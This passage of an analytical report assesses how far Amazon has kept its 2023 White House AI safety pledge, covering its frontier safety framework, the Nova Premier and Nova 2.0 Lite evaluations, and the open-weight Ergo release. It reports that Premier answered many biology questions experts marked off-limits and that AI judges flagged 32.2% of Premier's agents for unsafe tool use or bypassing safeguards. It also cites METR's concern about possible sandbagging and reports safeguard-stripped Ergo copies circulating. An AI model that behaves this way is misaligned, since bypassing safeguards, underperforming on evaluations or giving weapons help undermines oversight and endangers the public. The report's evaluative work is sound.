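President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the pledge did not depend on that order, which Biden signed three months after the companies made their promises. Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone". Amazon still cited them in the March 2025 copy of its Nova technical report. This is slight evidence of continued support, since Amazon first released the report under Biden and may have just left the reference in.

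A later law could also have ended the pledge, because the companies intended it to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The EU AI Act is binding and overlaps with what companies had promised voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for example, discusses guidance from the Act alongside the companies' own policies. But "regulations" most naturally means American ones, because the White House described the pledge as a step towards binding rules in the United States. California has a law on frontier AI, but the pledge does not specify whether a state law counts. To replace the whole pledge, a single law would also have to cover subjects as different as watermarks, bug bounties and the theft of model weights. The pledge therefore probably still stands, at least in part.

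It has become less important in practice, because Amazon has made newer promises on some of the same subjects and now mostly cites those.

### The Seoul commitments and Amazon's safety framework

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon and 15 other organisations made further voluntary commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each of them to publish a safety framework. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the strictest clause, in which companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those levels. The White House pledge did not tie release to test results in this way.

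Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework as part of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Amazon set three thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can:

- give a non-expert enough help, beyond what public sources offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value software flaws and automate their exploitation;
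- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Before releasing a frontier model, Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find out the most the model can do. It then tests whether its safeguards are good enough. If a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards fail, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better safeguards. Senior executives make the final decision.

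Amazon's promise is weaker than the Seoul clause because it rules out deploying such a model but not continuing to develop it. The thresholds are also high. A model could give real help to someone planning an attack without making success reliable, or do most of a researcher's work without replacing researchers altogether, and still fall below them. None of the thresholds covers bias or self-replication, both of which the White House listed for red-teaming.

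Amazon also promised to publish information about its safety evaluations in connection with each frontier model launch. Its later test reports may therefore not be a result of the White House pledge, even where they meet its terms.

### Nova Premier

The first full evaluation under the framework, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025. It covered what was then Amazon's most capable multimodal model. Krishna, Mehrabi and their colleagues all worked for Amazon, but they brought in two outside organisations, METR and Nemesys Insights. Nemesys had also tested the first Nova models.

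Nemesys asked Premier 120 biology questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and how to deliver a biological agent. Three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

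In their introduction, Krishna and colleagues wrote that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. That may be consistent with Nemesys's findings, given how high the threshold is. But someone who read only the introduction would not learn how often Premier answered questions it should have refused.

Amazon's own staff tested whether Nova Premier could help with cyber-attacks, which the original Nova report had covered in little detail. They used 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. Premier showed more knowledge of security than the older Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. In at least one, content filters stopped it before it could write a working attack. The solve rate therefore partly reflected the filters, although the framework calls for finding the most a model can do.

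METR raised the same problem about its part of the evaluation. It reviewed transcripts of Premier attempting six machine-learning research tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution. In a separate set of simulations, it saw no sign of sabotage or strategic deception. But filters had been running, so METR recommended repeating some tests without them to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability.

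In the simulations, several copies of a model also worked together or competed on a research task, while other AI models judged whether they had used tools unsafely or bypassed safeguards. Over 100 rounds, the judges flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to Premier's more complex behaviour and said that nothing crossed a threshold. Their explanation is possible, but it is not very reassuring that the more capable agent also broke more rules.

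### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next evaluation used a much larger human study. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. The exercise placed the model below the overall weapons threshold but found that it gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for those subjects. This is the clearest case of an outside test changing one of Amazon's safeguards. The paper does not give the size of the effect or report a follow-up study of whether the new filters removed it.

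They did publish scores on standard tests of dangerous knowledge and laboratory skill:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding mistakes in biology protocols, written answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
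| Virology troubleshooting | 15% | 30% | 29% |

On the last test, both newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. Amazon had left this test out of its July 2025 report on Premier. The White House pledge asked companies to disclose this sort of result, although a high score does not mean that a novice could use the model to make a virus, which also takes materials and practical skill.

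For cyber-attacks, Amazon's testers connected the model to practice networks and let it work alone, then with extra context, and finally with a person helping. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security tests. Krishna and colleagues at one point describe the cyber threshold as help for a "non-expert", although the framework sets it at a moderately skilled attacker. A beginner needs far more help, so this wording makes the threshold harder to reach. Elsewhere in the report they use the framework's wording.

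METR judged that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied from its own tests. METR had also given Amazon feedback on the framework while the company was writing it. Both facts make the judgement less independent than one based on tests METR had designed and run itself, though not necessarily wrong.

*Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how Amazon and another outside firm, Chatterbox Labs, ran frequent safety evaluations of the Nova 2 family during development, starting with early versions. Testing early gives developers time to fix problems, but the final model still needs to be tested.

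These reports remove most of the doubt about external red-teaming, for which Wang and colleagues had given Amazon a zero. They also fill much of the gap in published test results. The zero for covering all the listed risks is harder to overturn, because neither evaluation reports a test of whether the model could copy itself. The research tasks that METR reviewed measured a different ability.

### Insider threats, bounties and government access

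Amazon has disclosed more about weight security, where it had missed two points. In its framework, Amazon says engineers and data scientists must belong to specific permission groups and use a hardware security token to reach any model systems or data. It also says it checks employees' backgrounds where the law allows, watches for unusual access to sensitive material, and has a security team investigate. The framework applies to Amazon's frontier models generally, whereas the 2023 submission to the British government concerned Titan. Under Wang and colleagues' scoring, Amazon would probably now earn the point for restricted access, and perhaps the one for insider threats.

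In October 2025 Amazon answered a questionnaire for its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of a reporting scheme for AI developers. Asked directly whether it had an insider threat detection programme, the company referred readers to its framework instead of answering yes or no. The pledge required Amazon to give model weights the same protection as its most valuable trade secrets, but the company did not say that it did so.

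The questionnaire also included a question about incentives for reporting flaws. Amazon replied that it was continuing to invest in bug bounty programmes, but did not say whether they paid for reports of unsafe model behaviour or only for reports of ordinary security flaws. It also mentioned the Amazon Nova Trusted AI Challenge. The pledge allowed contests, but Amazon presented this one as a way to develop safer models, which is not quite the same as offering a prize for reporting a flaw in a released model.

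On sharing information with government, Amazon said that it was "engaging" with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. It did not name an agreement giving the centre access to its models, the kind of agreement that had earned OpenAI and Anthropic the point. Amazon also reported sharing information about security threats with government agencies. That may be valuable, but the pledge also covered the dangerous capabilities of AI models, and an agency can learn little about Nova's capabilities from information about attacks on Amazon's cloud.

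Amazon had also lost a point because it had not shown that its trust and safety teams had real power. It now describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy and compliance across the company. Under the framework, staff who test a model must report any crossed threshold to senior leadership, including the chief security officer. These are real responsibilities, but executives decide whether to release the model, and Amazon does not disclose the team's size or budget.

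Amazon's evidence that it is helping to address society's greatest challenges has become a little stronger, because its 2025 report includes grants as well as commercial services. One grant helped The Nature Conservancy build AI tools for environmental science. For public understanding of AI, Amazon again listed mainly training courses.

### Speech watermarks and training data

Amazon received its point for audio watermarking when it had no audio model. It has since released Nova Sonic, a speech model, and says that it embeds a "nearly imperceptible" watermark in everything Sonic generates. It calls the watermark robust but gives no figures for how well it survives compression or background noise. Amazon also says that users can check whether content came from Nova, but does not specify how to check a speech recording.

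Amazon still discloses little about the data and computing power used to train its models, though these omissions do not break the pledge. In the December 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM credited Amazon with four of the first 25 indicators, which cover training data and computing power. The company did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Premier or how much data it trained its models on. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* adds little, stating that the size of its datasets "could range from thousands to trillions of data points".

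### Ergo and the release of model weights

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office work, and let anyone download its weights. The promise to protect model weights covered only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so it did not rule out this release. Its purpose was to prevent theft and leaks, not to stop a company from publishing its own weights. If Ergo was in scope, Amazon would have had to protect its weights until the release.

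Whether the pledge covered Ergo depends on the disputed meaning of "current". Amazon (2026) reported that the model completed 65.4% of the tasks in its main software engineering test, against 55.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo is therefore far more capable than the models of July 2023, and if those models are the fixed baseline, the pledge's duties on red-teaming and public reporting apply to it. If the baseline moves with the industry, those duties almost certainly do not apply, because Ergo was behind the leading models when it appeared.

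Amazon's own framework is easier to apply. The company calls Ergo a "frontier" model, so under the framework it should have tested Ergo against the three thresholds before release and should publish information about those tests. The launch announcement gives scores on a dozen coding, science and professional-work benchmarks, but these do not measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

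Open weights also weaken the safeguards Amazon has relied on most. When Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite helped with radiological attacks, Amazon could add filters and monitoring because customers used the model through Amazon's servers. Someone who runs Ergo on their own hardware can leave out Amazon's filters, and Amazon cannot see what they ask. Protection then depends on the model's training, which others can undo. One day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, where Amazon had posted the weights.

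The licence forbids deliberately bypassing the safeguards and requires human oversight when people use Ergo for consequential decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment. According to Cornelißen, Amazon says it neither designed nor tested the model for uses the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. These terms give Amazon grounds to act against a business that breaks them, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. The hardware is a bigger obstacle for now. Even the smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of the latest data-centre chips, although anyone with enough money can rent them.
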